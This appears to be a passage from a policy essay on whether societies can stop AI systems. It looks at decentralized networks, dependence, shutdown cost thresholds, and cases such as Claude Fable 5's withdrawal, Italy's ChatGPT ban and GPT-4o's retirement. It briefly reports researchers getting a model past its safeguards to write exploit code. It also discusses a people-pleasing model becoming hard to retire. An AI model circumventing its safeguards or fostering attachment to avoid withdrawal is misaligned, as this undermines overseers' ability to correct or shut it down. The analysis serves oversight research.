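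Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. The network kept working because its software makes the puzzles easier when miners leave, and in early July it cut the difficulty by 28 percent. Miners moved their machines to other countries, especially the United States and Kazakhstan, and total computing power had recovered by about the end of the year. Cambridge's estimates suggest that China had around a fifth of the world's mining again by the autumn, despite the ban. These estimates are uncertain because they rely on where miners appeared to be.

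The case is good evidence that one powerful country cannot end a profitable network that others tolerate, but weaker evidence about what many countries could do together. China wanted mining off its own territory, and other governments were happy to receive the miners. If a model had helped someone start an epidemic, fewer countries might be willing to accept its operators.

Bitcoin miners also do not need fast connections to one another. A mine works almost as well after a move from Sichuan to Texas. If a language model were split across several machines and one of them moved that far, the data for every token would have to travel there and back. An AI network could also stop if it lost half its machines and the rest had too little memory to hold the model, whereas Bitcoin can continue with very few miners. Bitcoin pays people to keep it going. An AI network that relied on volunteers might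 lose many of them as soon as taking part became a crime, though one that paid well might not.

#### The disruption of GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and could control remotely. It appeared in 2011 and stole banking passwords. The FBI estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. The infected computers passed commands to each other, so the police could not stop the botnet by seizing one central server.

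In late May 2014, police forces in several countries, helped by security companies and university researchers, disrupted the way these machines found one another. Under US court orders, they redirected the machines' traffic to a replacement server that the criminals did not control. In July, the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with this server. The number of infected computers had fallen by only 31 percent, so the operation had cut off the criminals before most owners removed the program.

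This is strong evidence that a network without a central server can still be shut down. The machines needed a way to find each other, and investigators were able to interfere with it. The shared directories in Petals and Parallax do a similar job, so a government might also be able to use them to disrupt the network without visiting every participant's house. But the operation came nearly three years after the botnet appeared, and criminals began spreading a modified version within weeks of it.

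The comparison fails mainly because people whose computers were infected with GameOver Zeus were victims who were glad to be rid of it, while volunteers choose to run an AI model. After a disruption, the volunteers could install repaired software, reconnect and load the same weights. The infected machines also depended on criminals for commands, so they did little harm once those commands stopped. A decentralized AI network can take requests from any of its users, so cutting off one group would leave the others free to use it.

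## Dependence: systems that can be stopped only at a high price

Many people and institutions need the AI systems they use, so switching one off can itself do harm. The investigators who disrupted GameOver Zeus did not have to consider this kind of harm, because none of the botnet's victims needed it.

Dependence on an AI system is the loss that users or institutions would suffer if it stopped, even after they switched to the best available replacement. Heavy use therefore does not always mean high dependence. A law firm that sends 10,000 questions a day to one chatbot hardly depends on it if the firm could switch to an equally good one in an afternoon. A small hospital that uses AI to read 20 brain scans a night may depend on it far more if no radiologist is on duty.

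The loss also depends on how long the system stays off and how quickly the replacement improves. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans a day for a group of hospitals. After it stops, staff read 400 a day in the first week, 700 a day in the second and all 1,000 from then on. The backlog reaches 7 × 600 + 7 × 300 = 6,300 scans and then stops growing. If staff never read more than 400 a day, the backlog would grow by 4,200 scans every week.

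### Why adoption figures do not measure dependence

AI is already widely used. At least 700 million people use leading systems every week. In the US Census Bureau's business surveys, about a fifth of American firms report using AI. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in late 2025, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used it in at least one part of the business. McKinsey's figure is much higher partly because many of its respondents work for large organisations, where use by a single department is enough to count, while most American firms are small.

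Neither figure shows what would happen if the AI stopped. A bakery that asks a chatbot for slogans counts as a user, and so does a company that could not send invoices without AI.

What happens when people are without a system is a better sign of dependence than how much they use it, though people often judge dependence by use. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, participants mentioned lost abilities and distress when a chatbot was unavailable. They also named constant use as one cause of dependence, along with efficiency and the habit of delegating tasks. Some described friends who paused mid-conversation to look up an answer with AI.

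### Where dependence comes from

The simplest source of dependence is the lack of an equal replacement for the AI system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas human experts take years to train. A company that replaced 500 employees with AI could therefore add the equivalent of 500 more in a day, but could not rehire the original 500 as quickly.

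Even the people who stay may lose the skills to do the work themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had relied on software for one accounting process for years. When the firm switched to a less automated program, its accountants could no longer perform the process themselves. Reliance on the software had made them complacent, so they paid less attention to it, practised less and checked its results less carefully. The damage need not be permanent. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper by the same lead author, describes how a company and its employees recovered from this kind of disruption.

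The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before or after their clinics introduced a system that points out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. If AI caused the whole fall, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand when they worked without it. But the study compared two three-month periods without assigning patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the difference.

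A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they started using the system and 27.2 percent after they stopped. Chance could easily explain this difference, but the margin of error also allows for a fall to roughly 23 percent.

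Organisations also rebuild their work around a system. An insurer whose AI settles claims in a minute might promise customers an answer the same day, close two offices and sign contracts that assume the faster service. Without the AI, even a full staff of skilled claims assessors could not keep those promises. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt such workflows.

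Shared suppliers can make a fallback useless when people need it. If two hospitals agree to take each other's patients in an emergency but both run the same model, an order to stop that model disables both at once. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the number of backups matters less than what they rely on. Small companies may be the most exposed. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, tells ITPro that they are likely to depend on the same leading models, while large companies can afford a wider range. Barlet and Guccione sell security products, so they have an interest in making customers worry, but their explanations are plausible.

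People who may never use a system can still have a financial reason to keep it running. Barnett notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. The money they have already spent is gone whether or not the system stops, but lenders, shareholders and workers would lose future income if it did, and they know this. Barnett adds that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI, which would make stopping easier.

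Finally, people become attached to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes severe cases in which users consulted the AI over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, sometimes about whether to shower or eat first. They worried about message limits and losing their conversations. Most users would not suffer this way, but a few million distressed people could still put considerable pressure on a government.

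Other people may believe that an AI system can suffer and regard shutting it down as cruel. Storing the weights would answer part of this concern, because somebody could run the system again later. Partly for this reason, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, a promise that makes it easier to retire a model.

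### Unable to stop, or unwilling?

Dependence on an AI system leaves its off switch working. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A critic could reply that such an organisation can stop the system and simply prefers not to.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system monitors 300 patients and adjusts their medication. An engineer could disconnect it in a minute. The managers learn that it may have a dangerous fault, but they leave it on because the hospital has too few nurses to do its work, and they expect ten patients would die in the first week without it.

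If the system began giving lethal doses to 50 patients, the managers would disconnect it at once, so they must have been able to do so all along. In this sense, dependence limits people's willingness to stop a system, while released weights limit their ability to stop it, because no increase in danger would let a developer delete a file from a stranger's hard drive.

But because the managers depend on the system, they cannot disconnect it tonight without some of their patients dying. They could disconnect it safely in six months if they hired and trained more nurses.

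Whether the obstacle is inability or unwillingness can also depend on the actor. Suppose the law lets a parliament of 100 members shut down an AI system with 51 votes. The prime minister and 44 other members want to shut it down, but the remaining 55 fear for jobs in their districts. The prime minister is unable to stop the system, while parliament has the power to stop it but is unwilling to use it. If compensation for the lost jobs persuaded six more members, the shutdown would pass, so money could remove the obstacle without new technology or new legal powers.

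Organisations may also lack the technical ability to stop a system. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

The critic is right that people could switch off a system they depend on. But the switch-off objection is reassuring only if they would do so in time, and being able to switch the system off doesn't guarantee that.

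### When stopping is worth the price

Refusing to stop a system is sometimes the right decision. If stopping costs C and prevents a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p, then stopping pays when

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Stopping a system makes sense only if the probability of harm is higher than C / H, the cost of stopping divided by the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system might cause $1 trillion of harm and that stopping it would cost $20 billion. The threshold is then 2 percent. A fallback, meaning a tested way of carrying on without the system, might cut the cost of stopping to $5 billion, which would lower the threshold to 0.5 percent.

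The same figures show how much such a fallback would be worth. For each case, the table gives the cheaper option, either stopping the system or carrying on, and counts the expected harm as the cost of carrying on.

| Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cheaper choice without a fallback | Cheaper choice with a fallback | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Carry on, $1 billion | Carry on, $1 billion | None |
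| 1% | $10 billion | Carry on, $10 billion | Stop, $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | Stop, $20 billion | Stop, $5 billion | $15 billion |

At 1 percent, the fallback changes the decision. At 5 percent, people would stop the system anyway, but the fallback would save them more.

The model assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If released copies stayed in use and stopping prevented only half of it, both thresholds would double, to 4 percent and 1 percent. The model also treats stopping as all or nothing. A government might pause a system for a week while experts investigate, which is less disruptive than shutting it down for good and gives everyone better information.

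A more serious omission is the uncertainty about p, which nobody knows. Suppose three experts put it at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. Their average, about 2.03 percent, is just above the 2 percent threshold, but two of the three would advise against stopping, and a company that wants to continue can quote those two. The problem is worse for extinction. If someone values that harm at $1 quadrillion, the threshold for a $20 billion shutdown falls to 0.002 percent, and no one can reliably tell a probability of 0.001 percent from one of 0.003 percent.

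The model also adds up everybody's losses as if one person bore them all. Suppose one country would pay the full $20 billion but suffer only a tenth of the $1 trillion harm, with the rest falling on other countries. Its threshold would be 20 billion / 100 billion = 20 percent, ten times the threshold for the world. Within a country, people who lose their jobs because of a shutdown know they have lost something, but people it saved from a disaster may never find out. Compensation can narrow this gap if someone agrees to pay for it.

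### How dependence grows unnoticed

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much relies on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended moving in small steps and choosing flexible designs, so that people could correct their mistakes cheaply.

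Economists who study lock-in have explained why stopping becomes harder over time. In the 1980s, W. Brian Arthur showed that when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an early lead can keep growing even if a rival would have served people better. Paul David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later found little reliable evidence that the main rival layout was any better. An organisation that keeps its AI system for twenty years may likewise be unable to leave it, or may just be satisfied with it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses "lock-in" only where an earlier choice has put the alternatives out of reach. It finds this risk in expensive infrastructure that lasts for decades, and also in institutions and habits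 of thought.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push whole societies in this direction. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so each firm delegates a little more even if all would prefer to stop. People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. In the United States, a radiologist trains for at least nine years after college. If students began to avoid the field, hospitals would not notice a shortage for years, and training new radiologists would then take at least nine more.

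Kulveit and colleagues add that a state could come to rely on AI for its income. If most of its tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, shutting down their systems would take away the money it needed to help the people who lost out. They expect these pressures to reinforce each other until people's loss of influence is effectively irreversible.

Such dependence may not develop automatically. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals did not follow his advice, and in 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Hospitals, voters and governments may react long before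 the process is complete.

Dependence can still grow unnoticed, because nothing may happen to reveal it. The accounting firm's software worked, so its employees and managers didn't have to face the loss of skill until the firm replaced the program. Likewise, a company's AI system could pass every test, and the company could still not know how it would manage without the system.

Skills may also return more slowly than they disappear. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, points out that removing a system does not bring back experienced staff, unwritten knowledge or confidence in human judgement. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skill collapses once AI passes a certain level of ability, then recovers orders of magnitude more slowly after people lose access to it. In one version of the model, requiring people to do 20 percent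 of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than having no such rule. These results come from equations and still need testing in real workplaces, but they suggest having people work without AI one day a week as a precaution, which costs much less than retraining a profession.

### Two societies that stopped something they relied on

Societies have sometimes accepted very large losses to stop something they relied on. On the morning of 11 September 2001, after hijackers had crashed airliners into the World Trade Center, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. Controllers cleared about 4,500 aircraft from the sky in roughly two and a half hours. Airlines began to fly again two days later. Congress soon gave them $5 billion and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, to cover losses from both the closure and the fall in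 travel that followed.

Japan went without most of its nuclear power for much longer. Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, 54 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. By May 2012, all of them were off. Two restarted that July because the government feared shortages around Osaka, but they closed again in September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015. The government estimated that replacing nuclear power cost an extra 3.6 trillion yen (about $36 billion) in fuel in the year to March 2014. Household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused more deaths than the accident.

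These cases show that societies can stop systems they depend on, and they suggest what makes stopping easier. The American closure was expected to last days, and the aircraft, pilots and airports were still there when it ended. Japan had power stations that could burn more gas, coal and oil. Reactor operators there also had to shut down each reactor for inspection about every 13 months, and local governments then withheld their consent to restart, so nobody had to win a vote to close all 54 at once. A similar rule for AI would make a system easier to stop, because its permission to operate would lapse unless officials renewed it.

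The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. Both countries acted after a visible disaster, but people who want to stop an AI system before it causes a catastrophe would be asking others to accept similar losses based on a forecast, and forecasters might disagree. Both countries also had only a few operators to deal with. That would be true of a hosted model, but not of one whose weights anybody can download.

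### Why substitutes cut both ways

A good substitute makes any one AI system easier to stop. Barlet advises companies to have alternative models ready to avoid depending on a single provider, and a company that follows this advice has less reason to oppose an order against one model. But substitutes can also make it harder to stop all models of that kind, because people will entrust more of their work to AI if they know another model can always take over.

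Suppose, again with invented figures, that five equally popular models together provide $100 billion of value a year, or $20 billion each. If one stops, its users move to the other four and lose 2 percent of the value they received, or $0.4 billion a year. If all five stop, people have to go back to methods that do not use AI. If those methods recover 40 percent of the value, the loss is $60 billion a year, which is 150 times as much.

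Even the smaller figure holds only if the other four models have spare capacity. Each would have to handle 25 percent more work, and if their chips were already busy, some users would have to wait or do without.

The difference between replacing one AI model and giving up AI altogether matters most when models share the same danger. If only one model has a fault, its users can switch to another and lose little. If every leading model has the same dangerous ability, what matters is how much would be lost by stopping them all. Similarly, Japan's gas and coal plants allowed the country to do without nuclear power but left it more reliant on fossil fuels. A hospital that wants to be able to give up AI altogether needs a fallback that doesn't use AI, such as nurses who still know how to do the work themselves.

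## What happened when AI services were withdrawn

Few organisations give up AI to test how they would manage without it, but since 2023 companies and governments have withdrawn several popular AI services, and technical faults have interrupted others. When an interruption affects some people and not others, researchers can compare the two groups to estimate the effect of losing AI.

The length of a withdrawal and the amount of warning both affect how disruptive it is. People who expect a service back on Friday can postpone work until then, so a short withdrawal may look less disruptive than a permanent one. But people who lose a service without warning have had no chance to arrange a replacement, so the first few days may be the worst.

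### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to customers worldwide. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to use for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's foreign-national employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody the same day. A US official confirmed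 to Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could all do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the ability that had worried the government was still available in other models after the order ended access to Fable 5.

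On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the company disabled it, and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards. It came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead.

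The case is good evidence that a government can quickly end public access to a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew the models after a single letter, even though it disagreed with the letter and, as Fortune (2026) reports, had confidentially filed to list its shares earlier that month. American customers lost access too, which was more than the government had asked for. However, the directive left Anthropic's American employees free to run both models inside the company, so this was not a complete shutdown.

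The withdrawal of Fable 5 is much weaker evidence about dependence. Customers had used it for only three days, too short a time to dismiss staff or forget how to work without it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a company that had used Opus 4.8 earlier that week could go back to it.

Some customers may still have had trouble. An article in the National Law Review (2026) warned companies that Fable 5 might be running inside their sales platforms or programming tools, especially if those products switched to the latest model automatically. A company could then rely on a new model without having chosen it, and find out only when something stopped working. The article advised companies to find and redirect every connection to the two models, and to check whether a replacement would meet their promises to customers and their data-handling rules. Changing models can therefore take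 staff time even when another model is ready.

Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but neither of its statements includes figures for lost work or for customers who moved to other models, including open-weight ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that after Fable 5 returned, users objected to the new restrictions and to a limit on how much of their subscription they could spend on the model. Anthropic postponed the limit until 12 July. The complaints are some evidence that people valued the model, but they don't show whether people needed it, since people also complain about losing things they only like.

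The same article suggests that other countries now have a strong reason to develop their own leading models or find less restrictive suppliers. A foreign company could also protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own servers. If the easy withdrawal of Fable 5 in 2026 led many customers to do this, later models would be harder to withdraw.

### Removing one supplier from the US government

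The US government had begun a slower withdrawal in February. Anthropic had refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this meant that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using them, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a Pentagon designation.

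The six months suggest that officials expected some agencies to need time to replace Anthropic's models. This was potentially a harder test than the June order, because it would take away all of one supplier's models instead of only the newest two. But agencies could still buy models from OpenAI or Google, so they did not have to do without AI.

A phase-out can also make the loss harder to see. If an office spends five months moving its work to another model, the work may never stop for a day, so the loss appears as staff time and perhaps as slightly worse results. Measuring the office's dependence would require comparing its work before and after the change, and the court disputes make even the date of the change unclear.

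### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to the concerns. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, but programmers were already using it. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, publicly records much of their work, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in countries where ChatGPT remained available.

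The first estimate of the ban's effect comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. It tracked how often they published releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent normally published a release on a given day. In Italy, the ban cut this share by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, for two working days, after which the difference disappeared.

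Releases are rare, however, so this result depends on very few events. About 960 of the Italian programmers listed an organisation. At the normal rate, they would have published releases on

960 × 2 × 0.024 ≈ 46

occasions over the two days, so a fall of half means about 23 fewer. Broader measures of their work, such as the number of changes they made to code, showed no clear fall.

The two economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italians resolved fewer GitHub issues, which are reported faults and other tasks. But on the first two working days of the ban, programmers with newer accounts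 were about 10 percent more likely to do some productive work, and project owners accepted more of the changes these programmers proposed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had either distracted inexperienced programmers or given them wrong answers that they could not easily spot. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors. Today's models are much better at programming, so people would be less likely to benefit from losing access to them.

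Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. A combined measure of output (new projects, saved changes to code and requests to add code to a project) fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

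Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied only four days of the ban, just before Easter, and mainly measured whether each programmer did anything productive on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much programmers did over four weeks. The "less experienced" group also made up about half of one sample but a quarter of the other.

The longer study is probably the better guide to the effects of a ban that lasts for weeks, but its weekly results are uneven. Output was 7.9 percent lower in the first week, not clearly different from normal in the second and third, and 7.4 percent lower in the fourth. These results don't fit well with either a steady recovery as people adapted to the loss or a steady decline as they fell behind.

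#### What Italians used instead

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban. Over the week, about 9 percent more people used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations.

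Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Google's Bard, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, neither had launched in Europe yet.

GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, stayed available. If programmers had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in languages that Copilot fully supported. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output fell by 5.2 percent in projects that used only those languages and by 8.5 percent in projects that used only others. They conclude that few programmers switched. The difference could be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with some switching.

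All these estimates measure the loss that remained after people had found whatever replacements and workarounds they could. This is the right way to measure dependence, but it makes the Italian ban a poor guide to a complete shutdown, because a VPN could get around the ban but would not have helped if OpenAI had switched ChatGPT off everywhere.

Investors seem to have expected a larger loss than either study of programmers found. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies by their exposure to the technology. During the ban, shares in the more exposed companies performed about 9 percent worse than shares in the less exposed ones, and the effect was greater for smaller companies. This figure measures share performance, not lost output, and investors may have expected the ban to last much longer or feared that Italy would restrict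 other AI services too.

### A few hours or days without AI

Nobody chooses when an outage happens, so studying outages avoids one problem with studying bans. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, describes a study by Pengkai Lin and colleagues at Singapore Management University, who found eight major ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. During them, trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level.

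Trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had published news that day, and larger among professional investors than private ones. A separate analysis, He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, estimates that private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages.

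Lin compares the 10 percent fall in trading with the 3 to 7 percent fall that earlier research found during power cuts. But those power cuts affected only 0.5 percent of American electricity customers, so the comparison does not show that investors need ChatGPT more than electricity. A fall in trading is also not necessarily a loss, because an investor who waits two hours may pay almost the same price for a share, and some of the missing trades may have been bad ideas.

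Trading data also cannot show what people did while they waited. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Ten people completed the study, most of them students in their twenties.

Participants searched the web instead and found it laborious. Some asked other people for help, though they worried about being a nuisance. One, who usually had ChatGPT correct the English in her emails to her professor, decided that they did not have to be perfect. Others worked overtime or left tasks until the study ended. But two participants found people more helpful than AI, and several felt the work they had done without AI was more truly their own.

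So these ten people could do most of their work without AI, but more slowly or less well. The exception was work they had never learned to do without it. One undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People who cannot manage four days without AI are unlikely to volunteer, so a study like this will tend to underestimate dependence. The participants also knew that they would have AI back in four days, so they could postpone tasks they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

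Sudden outages affect even people who would never volunteer to go without AI. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examines Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024. It describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. These reactions are hard to interpret because the people who post about an outage are probably those who mind it most.

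### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Attachment had a more visible effect in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o's users could still talk to ChatGPT, and the new model was more capable in many ways, but some protested so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

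OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. For others, the loss was more personal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a comment, translated from Japanese, in which a user compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and described crying all morning.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, describes a similar, earlier reaction. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users experienced the change as the death of their companion, though the app was still running.

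Part of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the movement to keep GPT-4o into themes. Of these, 8,787 concern the company's response and whether people could trust the company, slightly more than the 8,548 about users' experiences with the model. Others discuss how much notice users should get and whether the replacement was ready. A company could reduce such complaints by handling a withdrawal better, even if it could not replace the model's personality.

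OpenAI announced the second withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it kept to its decision. It had given two weeks' notice and thought its newer models were now good enough to replace GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people. If the percentage is of all users, it counts many who did not pay and so may not have been able to choose GPT-4o.

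Even then, OpenAI did not stop running GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model remained available through the API, so a determined user could reach it through another program. The case therefore shows only that OpenAI could close one way of using a model after giving people time to prepare.

The protest also shows how a model can become harder to withdraw without trying to protect itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that people may come to oppose the retirement of a model tuned to respond to their emotions. Training that rewarded pleasing answers could be enough to have this effect. The paper suggests that the protest was closer to grief than to a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. Whatever the cause of the grief, the loss was real to the people who felt it, and their grief was enough to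 change a company's decision in August 2025.

### Doctors without their AI assistant

Most of the people in these cases had used AI for a few months or years and could fall back on what they knew before. If AI has weakened those skills, withdrawing it could cost more than its introduction gained. The loss is then

L = B + S,

where B is the improvement that AI had brought and S is the skill that people lost while using it.

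Suppose doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before they had AI, 32 percent with it and 22 percent after losing it (some of these figures are invented). AI raised the rate by 4 percentage points, but withdrawing it lowered the rate by 10. Six of those points came from the doctors' loss of skill.

The figures of 28 and 22 percent are close to the rates that Budzyń and colleagues found in Poland for doctors working without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. The fall was still associated with AI after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

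*Augmentation or erosion?* treats this only as an early warning, because a seasonal difference or a decline that had already begun could also have caused it. The clinics also still had their AI, so the study cannot show how quickly doctors would recover their skill if they lost the AI for good.

The later Norwegian trial found no clear loss, but this does not settle the question. Pedersen and colleagues used their national register's measure, which counts polyps of at least 5 millimetres rather than adenomas. If doctors had become worse only at spotting very small adenomas, the Polish measure could have fallen while the Norwegian one stayed the same.

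Pedersen and colleagues also mention recent studies of everyday practice that question whether AI helps doctors find as many extra growths as early trials suggested. If it doesn't, B is small, and a hospital whose doctors had kept their skills would lose little by giving up the system.

### Which kinds of AI remain untested

The cases differ mainly in how good a replacement people had.

| Withdrawal | Main replacement | Evidence of dependence |
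|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic's earlier models | Very weak, because the model was three days old |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | VPNs and programmers' own skills | Moderate for new programmers, but the studies disagree |
| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Waiting | Good evidence of use, but little evidence of harm |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | GPT-5 | Strong for a small group of attached users |
| AI in colonoscopy | Doctors' own skills | Uncertain, because the Polish result may have other causes |

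Fable 5 was probably the easiest to replace. Dependence seems to have been greatest when people had nothing else that could do the same job for them. For some users of GPT-4o, a more capable model could not replace the one they were used to. The Korean undergraduate could not replace ChatGPT with her own programming skills because she had never developed them.

None of these withdrawals took away all capable AI for long. The Italian ban came closest, but it happened when ChatGPT was new and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it.

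The deliberate withdrawals are also a biased sample, because people tend to withdraw the systems they can most easily do without. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when few people were still choosing it, and a regulator would probably hesitate much longer before withdrawing a system that controlled a power grid. These cases will therefore understate how much people depend on other systems. Outages do not have this bias, since they can affect any system, but engineers usually end them within hours.

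The largest gap in the evidence concerns companies where AI agents do the work and no staff could take over. Programmers lost access to a chatbot for four weeks in 2023, but their experience is weak evidence of how long such a company would need to recover.

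## Kill-switch laws and what an order could reach

The US government used export controls, which are rules for keeping sensitive technology out of other countries, to cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had no law written for halting a dangerous AI system. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed several such laws, most of which call for a kill switch, a technical or legal mechanism prepared in advance to halt an AI system quickly.

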